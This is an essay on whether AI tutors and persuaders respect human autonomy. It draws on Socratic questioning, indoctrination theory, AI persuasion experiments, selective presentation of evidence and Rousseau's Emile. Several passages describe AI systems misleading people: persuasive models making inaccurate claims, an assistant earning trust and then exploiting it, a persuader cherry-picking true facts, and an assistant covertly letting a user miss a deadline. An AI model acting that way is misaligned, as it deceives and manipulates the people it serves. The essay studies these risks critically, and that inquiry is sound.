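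Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its high street to cars. One campaigner asks a resident whether she worries about children crossing the road, whether she would enjoy a quieter street, and whether she would support the closure. She says yes to all three. Another campaigner might have asked her how her elderly neighbours would reach the chemist and what would happen to shops that rely on passing drivers, and she might have opposed the closure. In both cases, the campaigner would have said nothing false and she would have answered honestly. She may hold her view more firmly than if a campaigner had argued for it, because she gave the reasons herself.

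Socrates also steers the boy into a mistake. Once they have agreed that the line is between two and four feet long, three is the obvious guess. Of the 26 Argentine participants who reached this question, nearly half said three. Most of the others worked out that three times three is nine and moved to 2.5, which is also wrong. The mistake did the boy no lasting harm, because he could multiply three by three and see that his answer was wrong. The resident has no such calculation to check an answer with. Geometry therefore makes teaching by questions look safer than it is in politics or personal decisions, where a learner may never find out that a question misled her.

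### Koralus's reply

Koralus holds that a person can own a view that someone else's question led her to, and takes an example from introductory philosophy courses. A student believes that knowledge is justified true belief, and that looking at her watch justifies her belief about the time. A teacher asks her to imagine looking at her watch at noon and seeing that it shows noon, without realising that it is broken. Her belief would be true and justified, but most people judge that she would not *know* the time. She will probably give up the definition because it conflicts with her own judgement about the watch, rather than on the authority of Edmund Gettier, the philosopher who made such cases famous.

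Koralus generalises from this with the idea of erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means to do with questions). A person's judgement is in erotetic equilibrium if she could still hold it, by her own standards, whichever of an appropriate range of questions she considered. A question from outside has to help her reach such a judgement. The resident's view about the high street is not in equilibrium, since it would change as soon as she met the other campaigner. Koralus can therefore explain what went wrong in her case without condemning questions in general.

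A person doesn't need to have considered all of these questions, as long as doing so wouldn't change her judgement. If she has stocked her fridge with care, she can eat whatever looks good, and she would probably choose the same thing after thinking longer about her health and the trouble of going shopping. If the fridge contains mainly cake and champagne, questions that she herself thinks matter would probably change her first choice. Anyone who tried to answer every possible question would never decide anything. Koralus says people need to seek equilibrium only "weakly", which means at least responding to questions when they come up.

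The appropriate range leaves out many questions. A scientist doesn't have to rule out an evil demon who falsifies her observations, and someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to ask whether even lovelier friends are sitting at another table. Koralus admits that nobody can settle the limits of the range for good, because doing so would take another inquiry with its own limits. In practice he relies on communities of people seeking the truth. Philosophers, for example, often agree on which questions a good paper must address even when they disagree about the answers.

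But a community can overlook an important question. Nobody in the *Meno* asks whether Meno should own the boy. A view might survive every question that educated Athenians thought appropriate and still depend on the answer to one they never asked. Koralus can correctly reply that a community's list of questions improves over time, but it didn't improve soon enough to help the boy.

Koralus takes as his model a philosophy tutor who makes sure that a student knows the main views and questions in an area and helps her work through them to a considered view of her own. The tutor's opinions affect which questions come up, since he will at least raise the ones that he thinks his own view answers best. But he doesn't press that view, and a beginner may not be able to tell what it is. If she answers the questions differently and ends up disagreeing with him, the teaching has not failed, and both of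 them may be in equilibrium. He only prevents her from holding a view that, by her own standards, she would have to give up if she considered all the questions.

A tutor who keeps his opinions to himself leaves the student more room to form her own, but he also makes it harder for her to account for how his opinions affect the questions he chooses. It would be safer if he told her his opinions whenever she asked.

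Koralus concedes that a sophist, someone who argues to win rather than to find the truth, can look like a philosopher. Neither asking questions nor drawing a learner's attention to information she already has guarantees that the resulting view is her own. The questioner must also be trying to help her reach equilibrium. To do that, Koralus argues, it must itself be seeking the truth and be independent enough to have a position from which to help. An AI system would therefore have to be an epistemic agent, roughly something that forms and revises its own judgements. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice the learner cannot directly check whether the questioner is trying to help her, because she can see its questions but not its aims.

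### Telling a tutor from a sophist

This becomes harder if the questioner can predict everything the learner will say. Prediction alone is not a sign of manipulation, since any teacher can predict that a student will say four is twice two. The student says it because it is true. Likewise, the slave boy would have counted three halves if the tilted square had contained three. The resident's answer depended instead on which considerations a campaigner had just brought to her mind, and a sophist can predict such an answer just as well.

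A learner may be unable to tell an honest tutor from a sophist within one conversation. Suppose a woman is choosing a pension, and the best one for her also earns the sophist a commission. The sophist and the tutor could ask her the same questions in the same order. They would behave differently only if another pension were better for her, and she never sees that conversation. A clumsy sophist might give himself away by avoiding a topic, but one who could predict all her answers would also know which topics he could avoid without her noticing.

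She can make it harder for him to mislead her by asking which question a critic of his advice would most want her to consider, or by going through the reasoning again the next day from a different starting point. If he expects her to check, he has to raise the serious objections himself or risk discovery, so he has to act more like a tutor. But if he can predict exactly what she will check, he needs to be honest only about that. She learns more from checks he does not control, such as adding up the charges herself or asking an adviser who earns nothing from the choice. Koralus's own proposals give the user control of the system, which would reduce the number of sophists but would not help her recognise one.

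A harder case involves an honest questioner. Koralus allows a tutor and a student to reach equilibrium in different views. Perhaps one person could also settle on either of two views, for example about whether to move abroad for a job, and defend either against every reasonable question. A questioner who could predict her answers might then determine which view she reached by choosing where to start. Koralus could say that the judgement is still hers because it would survive further questions. That seems right, but the questioner would have chosen for her which of the two views she reached. An AI system with this much foresight should at least tell her that she could reasonably decide either way.

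### Letting learners choose the questions

Another way to limit steering is to let the learners ask the questions. Matthew Lipman developed Philosophy for Children in New Jersey in 1970, and many schools now use versions of it. In the English version, a teacher shows the class a story, picture or short film. The pupils think about it, write questions in small groups and vote on which one to discuss. The teacher then encourages them to give reasons, look for counterexamples and change their minds if they hear a good argument. One class discussed whether a patient who had not looked after themselves should get a healthy heart.

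The teacher still chooses the story and runs the discussion. Gorard, Siddiqui and See (2015) warn in *Philosophy for Children* that the lack of set topics leaves the method open to teachers' biases and beliefs, and they saw examples of this in schools. Some pupils complained that classmates voted for their friends' questions.

Gorard and his colleagues ran the first large English trial of the method. Lord, Dirie and colleagues ran a larger one, reported in *Evaluation of philosophy for children* (2021). It included 3,601 pupils, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophy for Kids Is not Math for Kids or Reading for Kids* (2021). Both trials randomly assigned schools either to start the programme or to carry on as usual. The effect sizes in the table are fractions of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary.

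| | Gorard and colleagues | Lord and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 22 with the programme, 26 without | 75 with the programme, 123 without |
| Reading | Effect size 0.12, about two months' extra progress | No evidence of an effect |
| Maths | Effect size 0.10, about two months' extra progress | No evidence of an effect |
| Other measures | Writing (0.03) and a test of reasoning abilities (0.07) | Two survey questions on social and communication skills, with no evidence of an effect |

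The gains in the first trial were small and may not have been real. Pupils in the programme began slightly behind the others in reading and maths and finished less far behind, but a gap this small can narrow by chance. Schools that ran the sessions well did no better than schools that ran them badly. Camden's *EEF defends philosophy report* records public criticism of the trial's methods at the time. The second trial is better evidence about attainment, but it may understate what the programme can do. The Education Endowment Foundation's *philosophy for children effectiveness trial* reports that 35 of the 75 schools were not running the programme at the expected level after two years, and six of those never ran it.

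Neither trial provides much evidence about autonomy, because both mainly measured attainment, and a child can improve at reading or become more independent without doing both. The two survey questions in the second trial came closer. Pupils reported whether they were good at explaining their ideas and whether they could work with someone who had different opinions. But children may judge themselves inaccurately, and neither question measures whether they think for themselves. A better test might be to have a trusted teacher confidently defend a mistake and see which pupils object.

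Teachers' impressions of the second trial were much more positive than its results. Of the teachers in the programme, 96% felt that pupils had become more respectful of others' opinions, and 93% that pupils could express their own views more clearly, but the pupil survey found no improvement in social and communication skills. The survey may have been too crude to detect a real change, or the teachers may have seen what they hoped to see. Developers who rely on users' impressions to show that an AI tutor has made people more independent will face the same uncertainty.

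## Giving reasons, and the line between education and indoctrination

Most teachers explain more than they ask, and a good explanation includes reasons that students can examine. In *The Language of Education* (1960), the American philosopher Israel Scheffler treated giving such reasons as the distinguishing feature of teaching. In his view, a teacher tries to get the student to believe something for the teacher's own reasons, as far as the student can grasp them, and not merely to believe it, which a liar could also achieve. The teacher therefore has to reveal those reasons, and the student may find fault with them.

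A teacher who meets Scheffler's standard could lose an argument to a pupil. Suppose a history teacher tells her class that a famous letter is a forgery because it mentions a town founded a century after the letter's date. A pupil looks the town up and finds that it is older than the teacher thought. If the teacher moves on to another argument without wondering whether the letter might be genuine, the town was probably never her reason for doubting it.

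According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one moral case for teaching this way is that educators owe students respect as rational beings, and so have a duty to develop their ability to respond to reasons. But people can't simply decide whether a reason will convince them, and a change of belief can upset someone's plans or sense of who she is. Stevens and Casey, in *Asking before Arguing?*, call this the "autonomy worry" about argument, and ask whether we need consent before we argue with people. The worry seems a good reason for tact, for instance about a grieving friend's religion, but it doesn't make argument a form of control, because autonomy doesn't require us to choose our beliefs at will. A belief can be a person's own if she would give it up on finding that the argument for it failed.

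### Four tests for indoctrination

*The Problem of the Criteria of Indoctrination* defines indoctrination in general terms as putting ideas into a student's mind in a way that bypasses her free and critical deliberation. Almost everyone agrees that this is wrong, but it is much harder to say how an observer could recognise it in a classroom. Philosophers have proposed tests based on what the teacher teaches, how she teaches it, what she intends and how the students turn out. Most of the cases in the table come from Ranalli's *Indoctrination* (2022), but those for intention do not.

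| Test | Teaching is indoctrination if | A case it handles well | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | it presents an ideology as correct | A teacher presents Marxism as established fact | A civics teacher explains why democracy is just |
| Method | it gives students beliefs without enabling them to evaluate those beliefs | A school punishes pupils who question God's existence | A sect trains its members in arguments for its doctrine and rebuttals to its critics |
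| Intention | the teacher wants students to believe something whatever the evidence | An official writes lessons to make children trust the leader no matter what he does | A sincere teacher passes on the dogma she grew up with and thinks she is showing pupils the evidence |
| Outcome | it leaves students ignoring or dismissing relevant challenges | ISIS instructors teach recruits to ignore other possibilities | Pupils learn that the Earth is round and never take flat-Earth arguments seriously |

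A defender of the content test could limit it to false or unjustified ideologies, but reasonable people disagree about which ones those are. They would have to settle their political and religious disputes before they could apply the test.

The sect is a serious problem for the method test. Its members can give reasons at length and answer many objections, yet most of us would still say the sect had indoctrinated them. The test also wrongly classes some legitimate teaching as indoctrination, because teachers sometimes have to get students to accept a principle of reasoning before anyone can usefully debate it.

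The intention test comes from Ivan Snook, who wrote about indoctrination in the 1970s. Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, argues that a teacher can indoctrinate without intending to, and that the debate over method, content and intention leaves out what the learner goes through. Burtt (2007), in *Intention Is Not Enough*, also criticises Snook and prefers the account of Thomas Green, who asked whether learners base their beliefs on evidence. The intention test is also awkward for AI, because a system might have no intentions, or have some that its developers neither chose nor know about, and its users could become just as dogmatic in either case.

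The outcome test seems to come closest to what is bad about indoctrination. Ranalli defends a version of it and allows that some indoctrination, such as the lesson about the round Earth, may be harmless. It would be better to say that most of these pupils aren't closed to evidence. They ignore flat-Earth arguments because they have good grounds to expect them to fail, and they would presumably reconsider if photographs from space showed a flat Earth. The test's main drawback is that a dogmatic habit of mind may take years to show. Someone who has to judge a lesson today can only look for warning signs, such as penalties for asking questions, which concern the teaching method rather than its outcome.

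Sonia Maria Pavel, a political philosopher, doubts that any such test will work. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), she imagines a student who takes only one course in political philosophy. The professor has to decide whether to include Marx and how much Rawls to leave out. The student can't assess these choices without more or less becoming a philosopher herself. Pavel concludes that trying to draw a line between education and indoctrination is a mistake, and that people accuse schools of indoctrination to avoid arguing openly about what schools should teach.

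She is probably right about many public disputes. A teacher in Idaho recently got into trouble for a classroom sign that read "Everyone is welcome here", and no definition of indoctrination would have settled that argument. But a blurred line can still have clear cases on either side, such as an ISIS training camp and a physics lesson, which differ in more than their subject. Her syllabus example raises a different difficulty, because the professor could give honest reasons for everything she says in class and still shape her students' views by what she leaves out.

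### Beliefs that have to come before reasons

Peters's point that habits come before reasons also applies to beliefs, including the rules by which children will later assess everything else. A girl who asks why it matters if her beliefs contradict one another will be satisfied by a reason only if she already cares about reasons. Philosophers call this the paradox of indoctrination. Education aims to produce people who hold their beliefs rationally, but it has to begin by getting them to accept principles they can't yet evaluate. If that counts as indoctrination, a propagandist could say that schools differ from him only in which doctrine they teach.

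Harvey Siegel, an American philosopher who developed Scheffler's ideas, answered this in *Educating Reason* (1988). He agreed that adults must instil some beliefs without giving reasons, but denied that this alone is indoctrination. It becomes indoctrination if the child ends up holding the belief without regard to evidence. A father can tell his three-year-old that hitting is wrong, explain why once she can follow, and take her objections seriously when she is ten. Some beliefs he instils, such as that one should ask for reasons, make it easier for her to question the others.

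Siegel's reply seems correct, but it means that whether early teaching counts as indoctrination depends on what happens later. Two fathers may treat a three-year-old identically even if only one of them will explain himself in a few years. The reply also excuses a teacher only if the learner will become able to assess the belief. An AI system that told an adult to accept its conclusions now because the reasons were beyond her could not use this excuse unless she would later be able to follow them.

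In *Autonomy and Control: Toward a Theory of Legitimate Influence* (1975), Kenneth Strike, another philosopher of education, tried to say more generally when influence is acceptable. The essay appeared in a book about open education, a movement that wanted pupils to choose their own activities and teachers to use as little authority as possible. According to Brian Hendley's 1978 review of the book, Strike held that teachers may influence young people as long as this promotes young people's own autonomy. On his account, an autonomous person has the skills and attitudes needed to reach a true picture of the world by rational means, and a correct understanding of himself and his role in it. Leonard Waks argued in the same book that freedom takes more than the absence of interference. For example, a child who wants to play the piano needs a piano and lessons.

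Strike's theory explains why leaving children alone may do little for their independence, and it is an early form of the idea that influence and autonomy can go together. But it gives a lot of power to whoever decides what a "correct understanding" of one's role is, since that person could treat any dissenter as not yet autonomous. It also judges influence by its overall effect, which makes it more useful than Scheffler's condition for judging a whole upbringing but less useful for judging a single lesson. Suppose a teacher presents an invented historical document as real, and this somehow makes her pupils better at questioning sources. She may have promoted their autonomy on balance, but she hasn't taught them about that document in Scheffler's sense, because she never told them it was invented.

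### Lessons that change opinions

Teachers can change what students think by giving them reasons or by passing on conclusions. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni and colleagues (2017) studied new textbooks that China introduced between 2004 and 2010 with the stated aim of shaping young people's political views. They surveyed about 2,000 Peking University students. Because provinces switched to the new books in different years, the researchers could compare students who had used them with otherwise similar students who had used the old ones. Those who had used the new books thought better of how China is governed, held different views about democracy and were more sceptical of free markets.

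Peking University admits some of the strongest students in the country, so academic ability didn't make them immune to the textbooks' influence. However, the survey measured the students' opinions, not how they held them. A student who could defend her view of markets against a good economist might give the same answer as one who had only memorised a chapter for an exam. The study is good evidence that textbooks can transmit political conclusions, but it doesn't show whether the students had become closed to other views, as the outcome test requires.

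Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, studied teaching that relied much more on argument. They assigned 1,332 university students to a lesson on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Students read a philosophy article, had the option of watching a related video, and then discussed the topic in small groups for fifty minutes. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also collected campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others.

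These students could argue back, and many did not change their minds. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the argument, the video or a wish to please the teaching assistant had influenced the others. In a second study of 730 students, they showed a film with footage of factory farms to only half of those who read and discussed the article. Agreement that eating such meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between those who saw the film and those who didn't. This suggests that the article and discussion made the difference. The film wasn't merely an appeal to emotion, though. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, uses this sort of film as an example of how someone can give people moral reasons without stating them.

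A change of opinion therefore doesn't show whether students were responding to the quality of the reasons. One could test this by giving some students a good argument and others a bad argument for the same conclusion. If both worked equally well, the students would be responding only to the appearance of reasons. Research on AI persuasion has come close to making this comparison.

### Do people respond to the reasons an AI system gives?

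In an encouraging early result, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect was still there two months later. This suggested that many people who believe conspiracy theories will change their minds if someone patiently answers their actual arguments.

*Just the Facts* (2026) tested whether the facts were responsible for the drop in belief. An AI system that could offer facts and counterarguments, but had no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was trying to persuade. A system told to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterargument reduced it by only 3.8 points. People were therefore responding mostly to the content of what they read, and much less to a friendly manner or to the fact that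 a machine disagreed with them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in politics. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models, which were told to persuade them of a particular position. Of the eight strategies tested, supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best. It shifted people's views by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing and moral reframing, two techniques from political psychology, did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point.

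The most persuasive systems were the ones that behaved most like a well-prepared lecturer, which a defender of the argument from education might welcome. But the instruction to rely on information also made the systems less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions and 62% when told to rely on information. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

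The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model producing as many factual claims as possible runs out of accurate ones. But it matters little to the listener whether the falsehoods caused the persuasion, because she ends up with them either way.

She is also unlikely to notice when a claim is false. In their 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly listeners felt that it had "lied or made things up". The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. The number of claims a persuader made predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims. The AI systems made about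 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers held a system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached elite debaters.

Short conversations give people even less chance to judge. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked to AI assistants about factual questions for little more than a minute on average. The study found no sign that the assistants persuaded better when they argued for the truth. Participants had felt very unsure of their own answers to the questions that mattered most for this result, so they had little to check the assistant against. Assistants that had been helpful earlier persuaded more than unhelpful ones. Relying on a track record is sensible when you can't assess an argument, but a dishonest assistant could earn trust on questions people can check and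 then use that trust to mislead them on questions they can't.

People in these experiments thus responded to factual claims without being able to tell which were true. But Scheffler's kind of teaching requires students who can find fault with a bad reason.

Better AI systems may largely solve the problem of accuracy. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of persuasive chatbots, an automated check rated about 96% of 12,681 claims as more likely accurate than not. If AI systems keep improving, the larger worry will be a persuader that says only true things but chooses which ones to mention.

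### True reasons for one side only

McKenna describes a historian who claims to set out the plain facts about a favourite figure but selects only the flattering ones. The historian gives real reasons, and readers who come to admire the figure do so because of them. This arguably counts as rational persuasion, but McKenna calls it clearly manipulative.

Suppose a mother wants to know whether starting school an hour later improves exam results. Of twenty sound studies, ten found that it does and ten found that it doesn't. Each favourable finding is twice as likely if later starts help as if they don't, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2. Each unfavourable finding has a ratio of one half. She begins with even odds. Because the studies are independent, she can multiply her odds by the ratio for each study she hears about.

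| What she hears | Her odds that later starts help | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty studies | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Five favourable studies, taken at face value | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| Five unfavourable studies, taken at face value | 1 to 32 | 3% |
| Five favourable studies, from a speaker who she knows picked them from twenty and would mention only favourable ones | About 1.2 to 1 | 54% |

A speaker who knows all twenty studies can therefore make her almost certain of either answer without saying anything false. Checking the five studies won't help her, because they are all sound. Even if she followed every step and raised every objection she could think of, she would still be 97% certain.

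The last row shows what she should believe if she knows how the speaker chose the studies. Suppose each study has a two in three chance of a favourable result if later starts help, and a one in three chance if they don't. A speaker with twenty studies to search will almost always find five favourable ones if later starts help, but he will also find five about 85% of the time if they don't, so she learns very little from his success. If he had only six studies to choose from, five favourable ones would be much stronger evidence, and she could reasonably be about 95% confident that later starts help.

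A one-sided case is therefore weaker evidence when the speaker had more material to search. We often treat a long list of good arguments as a sign that a position is right. This works fairly well with people, who have limited time and would struggle to find many good arguments for a bad position, but it works badly with an AI system that can search the whole literature on a subject and write the case for either side in seconds.

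Scheffler's standard can explain what the speaker does wrong. If he has read all twenty studies, the five he mentions can't be his reasons for believing that later starts help, since the full set leaves the question open. He is therefore offering her reasons that don't convince him. The AI systems in most of these experiments were in a similar position, because the researchers had assigned them a side. If a listener had refuted one of their arguments, they would have had an incentive to produce another, like the history teacher who has lost the point about the town. A system that sincerely looks for the truth and reports the reasons that actually led it to a view would do better, though its listener might have as much trouble recognising it as the woman choosing a pension would have recognising an honest tutor.

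It helps to tell people that a speaker is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that chatbots persuaded people less when they disclosed this intention, as one would expect if listeners discount a case they know is one-sided. But a warning can't supply the missing evidence. Suppose fifteen of the twenty studies had been favourable instead of ten. The full set would give the mother good grounds to be nearly certain that later starts help. If she heard about only five and discounted them properly, the persuader wouldn't mislead her, but she would still be at 54% and know little more than before.

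### Presenting the best opposing case

The natural remedy is to require the speaker to present the best case for the other side. If the speaker also has to describe the five unfavourable studies, the mother returns to 50%, where all the evidence would have left her. Some schools already have a legal duty to present political questions in a balanced way. The requirement also fits Scheffler's idea of teaching, because a learner can judge a teacher's reasons much better if she knows what an informed critic would say about them.

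A speaker could comply with such a duty and achieve very little. Real studies vary in quality, and a speaker who chose five weak ones, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.9, would only lower the mother's confidence from 97% to about 95%. She might even be easier to mislead afterward, because she would think she had heard both sides. It is therefore better for someone who holds the opposing view to choose the opposing evidence. The mother could ask a second AI system for it, but two systems with similar training may overlook the same studies.

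Equal time can mislead people too. If eighteen studies were favourable and two were not, hearing two from each side would leave the listener 50% confident when she should be almost certain. Ranalli gives the example of a history class that discussed Holocaust denial as if it were an informed position, which would give pupils a false idea of the evidence. The speaker should aim to leave the listener about as confident as she would be if she had heard all the evidence. He can often do this in one sentence, by telling her that there are twenty good studies and how many are on each side. An outsider can also check that sentence more easily than a long conversation.

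Brevity matters because people can only take in so much. Someone who has read 37 claims in favour of a policy may not be helped by another 37 against it, particularly if she can't tell which are true. An AI system could give her the two or three considerations on each side that an expert would think most important, and go into detail where she asks. The system would then have to decide what is most important, as Pavel's professor does when she writes a syllabus. No teacher can avoid such choices, but she can tell her students how she made them and where to find what she left out.

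The effect of adding an opposing case would be fairly easy to test. In the second study of meat ethics, the students read an article called *Basic Argument for Vegetarianism*. Researchers could repeat the lesson and also give half of the students the best philosophical defence of eating meat. If most of the change in opinion remained among those students, that would be some evidence that the students had responded to the strength of the argument. If it disappeared, the original lesson may have worked mainly because the students read only one side.

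## Guidance hidden in the learner's surroundings

If a teacher mentions only the favourable studies, a suspicious student can ask what she left out. By contrast, the tutor in *Emile* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau's book on education, gives his pupil no orders and few explanations. He arranges what happens to Emile, who believes that he is doing as he likes and learning from events.

### The beans and the melons

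Rousseau thinks a child can only understand property by owning something. The tutor waits until Emile has watched a gardener at work and wants a garden too. The tutor then offers to do the digging and lets Emile think this is for the tutor's own pleasure. They plant beans and water them every day. The tutor tells Emile that the beans belong to him because he has put his time and labour into them.

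One morning Emile finds the beans torn up. He cries, and the tutor shares his anger. Robert, the gardener, tore them up because Emile and the tutor had dug up his rare Maltese melons to plant the beans. Robert adds that he works the land his father worked, and that no land is left unclaimed. They apologise, and the tutor offers half the crop in return for a corner of the garden. Robert lets Emile have it for nothing, as long as he leaves the melons alone.

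The tutor probably knew about the melons, though Rousseau never says outright that he planned this quarrel. Rousseau tends to leave such things out. In *Book III* of *Emile*, the boy works out how a conjuror at a fair makes a wax duck follow a piece of bread, and the crowd applauds when he performs the trick himself. When he tries again the next day, a boy hidden under the table uses a strong magnet to make the duck swim away from him, and the crowd laughs. A critic found it odd that a conjuror should fear competition from a child. Rousseau answered in a footnote that the conjuror had learned his part beforehand, and that he himself was not writing for people who expected to be told everything.

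### Lost near Montmorency

A later lesson is about finding one's way by the sun. Emile and the tutor note that a forest lies north of Montmorency, a town near Paris, and Emile asks what use it is to know this. The tutor says they will drop the subject if they find it has no use. The next morning he suggests a walk before breakfast, and they get lost in the forest. By noon Emile is hungry and in tears. The tutor asks whether Emile thinks his tutor is any better off. In fact the town is just behind a thicket too tall for the boy to see over.

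The tutor then reminds Emile of what they saw the day before. Emile recalls that the forest is north of the town, so the town must be to the south. He also knows that shadows point north at midday, and realises that they should walk the opposite way. They soon see the town, and he decides that astronomy is some use after all. Rousseau is sure that Emile will remember this for the rest of his life, whereas he would have forgotten a lecture by the next day.

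| | The beans | The forest |
|---|---|---|
| What the tutor controls | Where Emile plants, how attached he becomes to the beans and probably what Robert does | The route, the timing and what the tutor admits to knowing |
| What Emile believes | The garden was his own idea and the quarrel was an accident | They are both lost |
| What he learns | That labour gives people a claim to land, and that whoever worked it first comes first | How to find south at midday |
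| Whether he can check it | Hardly, because Robert is his main evidence | Yes, on any sunny day |

The last row matters most. Emile would have learned the same thing from the sun if he had really been lost. But a tutor who thought land should belong to the whole village could have given Robert a different speech, and Emile would have learned that theory of property just as firmly, from what he took to be experience.

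### Is staged freedom still freedom?

Rousseau's defence is that we lose freedom when other people's wills limit us, but not when things do. A boy who breaks his bedroom window and then sleeps in a draught has nobody to resent or obey. Rousseau also thinks that orders make children stupid and dishonest. A child has no reason to learn the signs of rain if someone else always watches the clouds for him, and he has good reason to lie if it lets him avoid punishment. If adults keep telling him to do things for his own good when he can't understand why, he will grow up to believe any charlatan who says the same.

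These are good reasons to let children learn from consequences, but they don't justify faking the consequences. If the boy keeps breaking windows, Rousseau's tutor locks him in a dark room for several hours. Someone then suggests that the boy offer to stop breaking windows in return for his release, and the tutor congratulates the boy on his excellent idea. The tutor is in control throughout, but the boy thinks he has negotiated a deal. Rousseau openly acknowledges this. He writes that there is "no subjection so complete as that which preserves the forms of freedom", and advises the tutor to let the pupil always think he is in charge.

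Children who take orders at least know who gives them. Rousseau complains that these children study their masters for weak spots, and he counts it an advantage of his method that Emile never does. But a child who looks for his master's faults may also notice when the master is wrong, and Emile has lost this protection without knowing it.

A defender could reply that Emile is still a child, so the tutor is not yet overriding choices that are fully his own. That doesn't help anyone who wants to treat adults the same way. A defender could also say that some staging only saves time, by teaching what ordinary experience would have taught anyway. A fire drill teaches people roughly what a real fire would, at much less risk, and the walk in the forest is similar. This seems a fair defence of the forest lesson but a poor one of the bean lesson, since ordinary experience would not reliably have taught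 Robert's view of property to Emile.

### The tutor's advantages in an AI system

Rousseau wants the tutor to foresee every step Emile takes and every word he says, and to control everything around him. Few people have ever had both powers over anyone but a very young child. An AI system that manages someone's calendar, messages, searches and shopping could gain much of both. Emile's tutor is therefore a closer model for such a system than a teacher who argues or asks questions.

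Emile receives short notes inviting him to dinners and boat trips, but often nobody is free to read them to him until it is too late, so he starts trying to read them himself. An AI assistant could do something similar to a student who relies on it for reminders. It could let her miss a deadline so that she learned to keep track of her own work. She would think she had forgotten it, and she might even become better organised.

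The tutor has limits that an AI system would not share. He has only one pupil, and Rousseau says that a lesson described in two pages may take a year. He also needs helpers, such as Robert the gardener and the conjuror, and any of them might tell Emile the truth. An AI system could arrange small events for millions of people at once, without helpers who might reveal what it was doing. But a user, unlike Emile, can usually leave by closing the app, or ask someone else.

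Koralus worries that the more a system with its own model of the world mediates our decisions, the less we can learn from contact with reality. For example, we might never think through an option that the system had already ruled out. Emile has the same problem. Rousseau wants him to learn from things, but when the tutor has arranged those things, Emile mostly learns what the tutor already believes.

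### Is some steering unavoidable?

One could defend hidden guidance by saying that nobody ever chooses in neutral surroundings. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues this about nudges, which change what people do without changing the options they have. In passages of *The Ethics of Influence* (2016) that Koralus quotes, Sunstein argues that nudges and "choice architecture", the setting in which people choose, are inevitable, so it is pointless to object to them in general. An employer offering a pension plan, for instance, can't avoid influencing new staff. It can enrol them unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or make everyone decide. The last option forces people to fill in a form before they can get on with their work, and the order of the answers might still sway them. Sunstein does say that officials should be open about their nudges, avoid manipulation and never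 use nudges for illegitimate ends, such as entrenching the government.

Koralus first replies that framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are presented in another way, are less common than popular books suggest. Researchers have had to work hard to find large and reliable ones, and some shrink with experience. For example, people tend to value a thing more once they own it, but this effect is weaker among those who have traded a lot. Koralus also cites Maier and colleagues (2022), who found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. If many ways of presenting a choice lead to the same decisions, choosing one of them doesn't steer people.

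This is a good answer to the claim that someone is always steering us. It is weaker against defaults, which Sunstein considers the most important nudges and Koralus accepts we can't do without, because nobody has time to decide everything. It may also be weaker against AI. An average across nudges that human designers have tried is weak evidence about a system that could test hundreds of versions on the same person and keep the ones that worked.

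Koralus's second reply is that an unplanned setting differs from a designed one. Sunstein counts a steep hill, a gust of wind and even a full moon as choice architecture. Koralus says that we might as well count the unexplored Amazon rainforest as garden architecture. Many old cities grew without a planner, and we lose a useful distinction if we call the result urban planning.

Koralus seems right about this. A steep hill may lead walkers to take another road, but nobody is responsible for that effect, and nobody will try another way to divert them if they climb it anyway. Emile's tutor is responsible for what he does, and he would try something else if his first attempt failed. Emile had to grow up in some surroundings, but they didn't have to include a coached conjuror.

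Sunstein's argument is stronger for AI in one respect. A search engine has to put some result first, and if it can predict what a user will conclude from each possible order, its influence on her isn't accidental. Medieval builders, by contrast, could lay out a street without considering its effect on modern shoppers. The search engine can still sort results by a rule that the user knows and can change, such as date or price, instead of choosing the order that leads her to a particular conclusion.

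Koralus would also judge a default by how it affects people's ability to adapt. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a pension based on their final salary and had little to decide, which probably left them less prepared when the system changed and they had to plan for themselves. Automatic enrolment may put people in a good plan today and leave them just as unprepared for the next change. Emile's tutor does better by this standard because he leaves Emile able to find his way home, even though he deceives him. An employer can be completely open about the default while its staff learn nothing about saving. An educator should therefore be honest with people and also make them more independent, since honesty does not guarantee independence.

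Sunstein has suggested that AI could tailor nudges to individuals. Warning labels on sugary drinks, for example, have little effect on people with poor self-control, who need them most, and more effect on people who neither need nor like them. Koralus doubts that anyone would buy an assistant that confronted them with gruesome warnings. But people do pay for apps that block distracting websites. The deciding factor is whether they set up the arrangement themselves. Koralus's objection about accountability is more convincing. People can discuss and complain about a label that a government shows to everyone, but if each person gets a different nudge, they may never realize there is anything to discuss.

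### Would it help to tell the learner?

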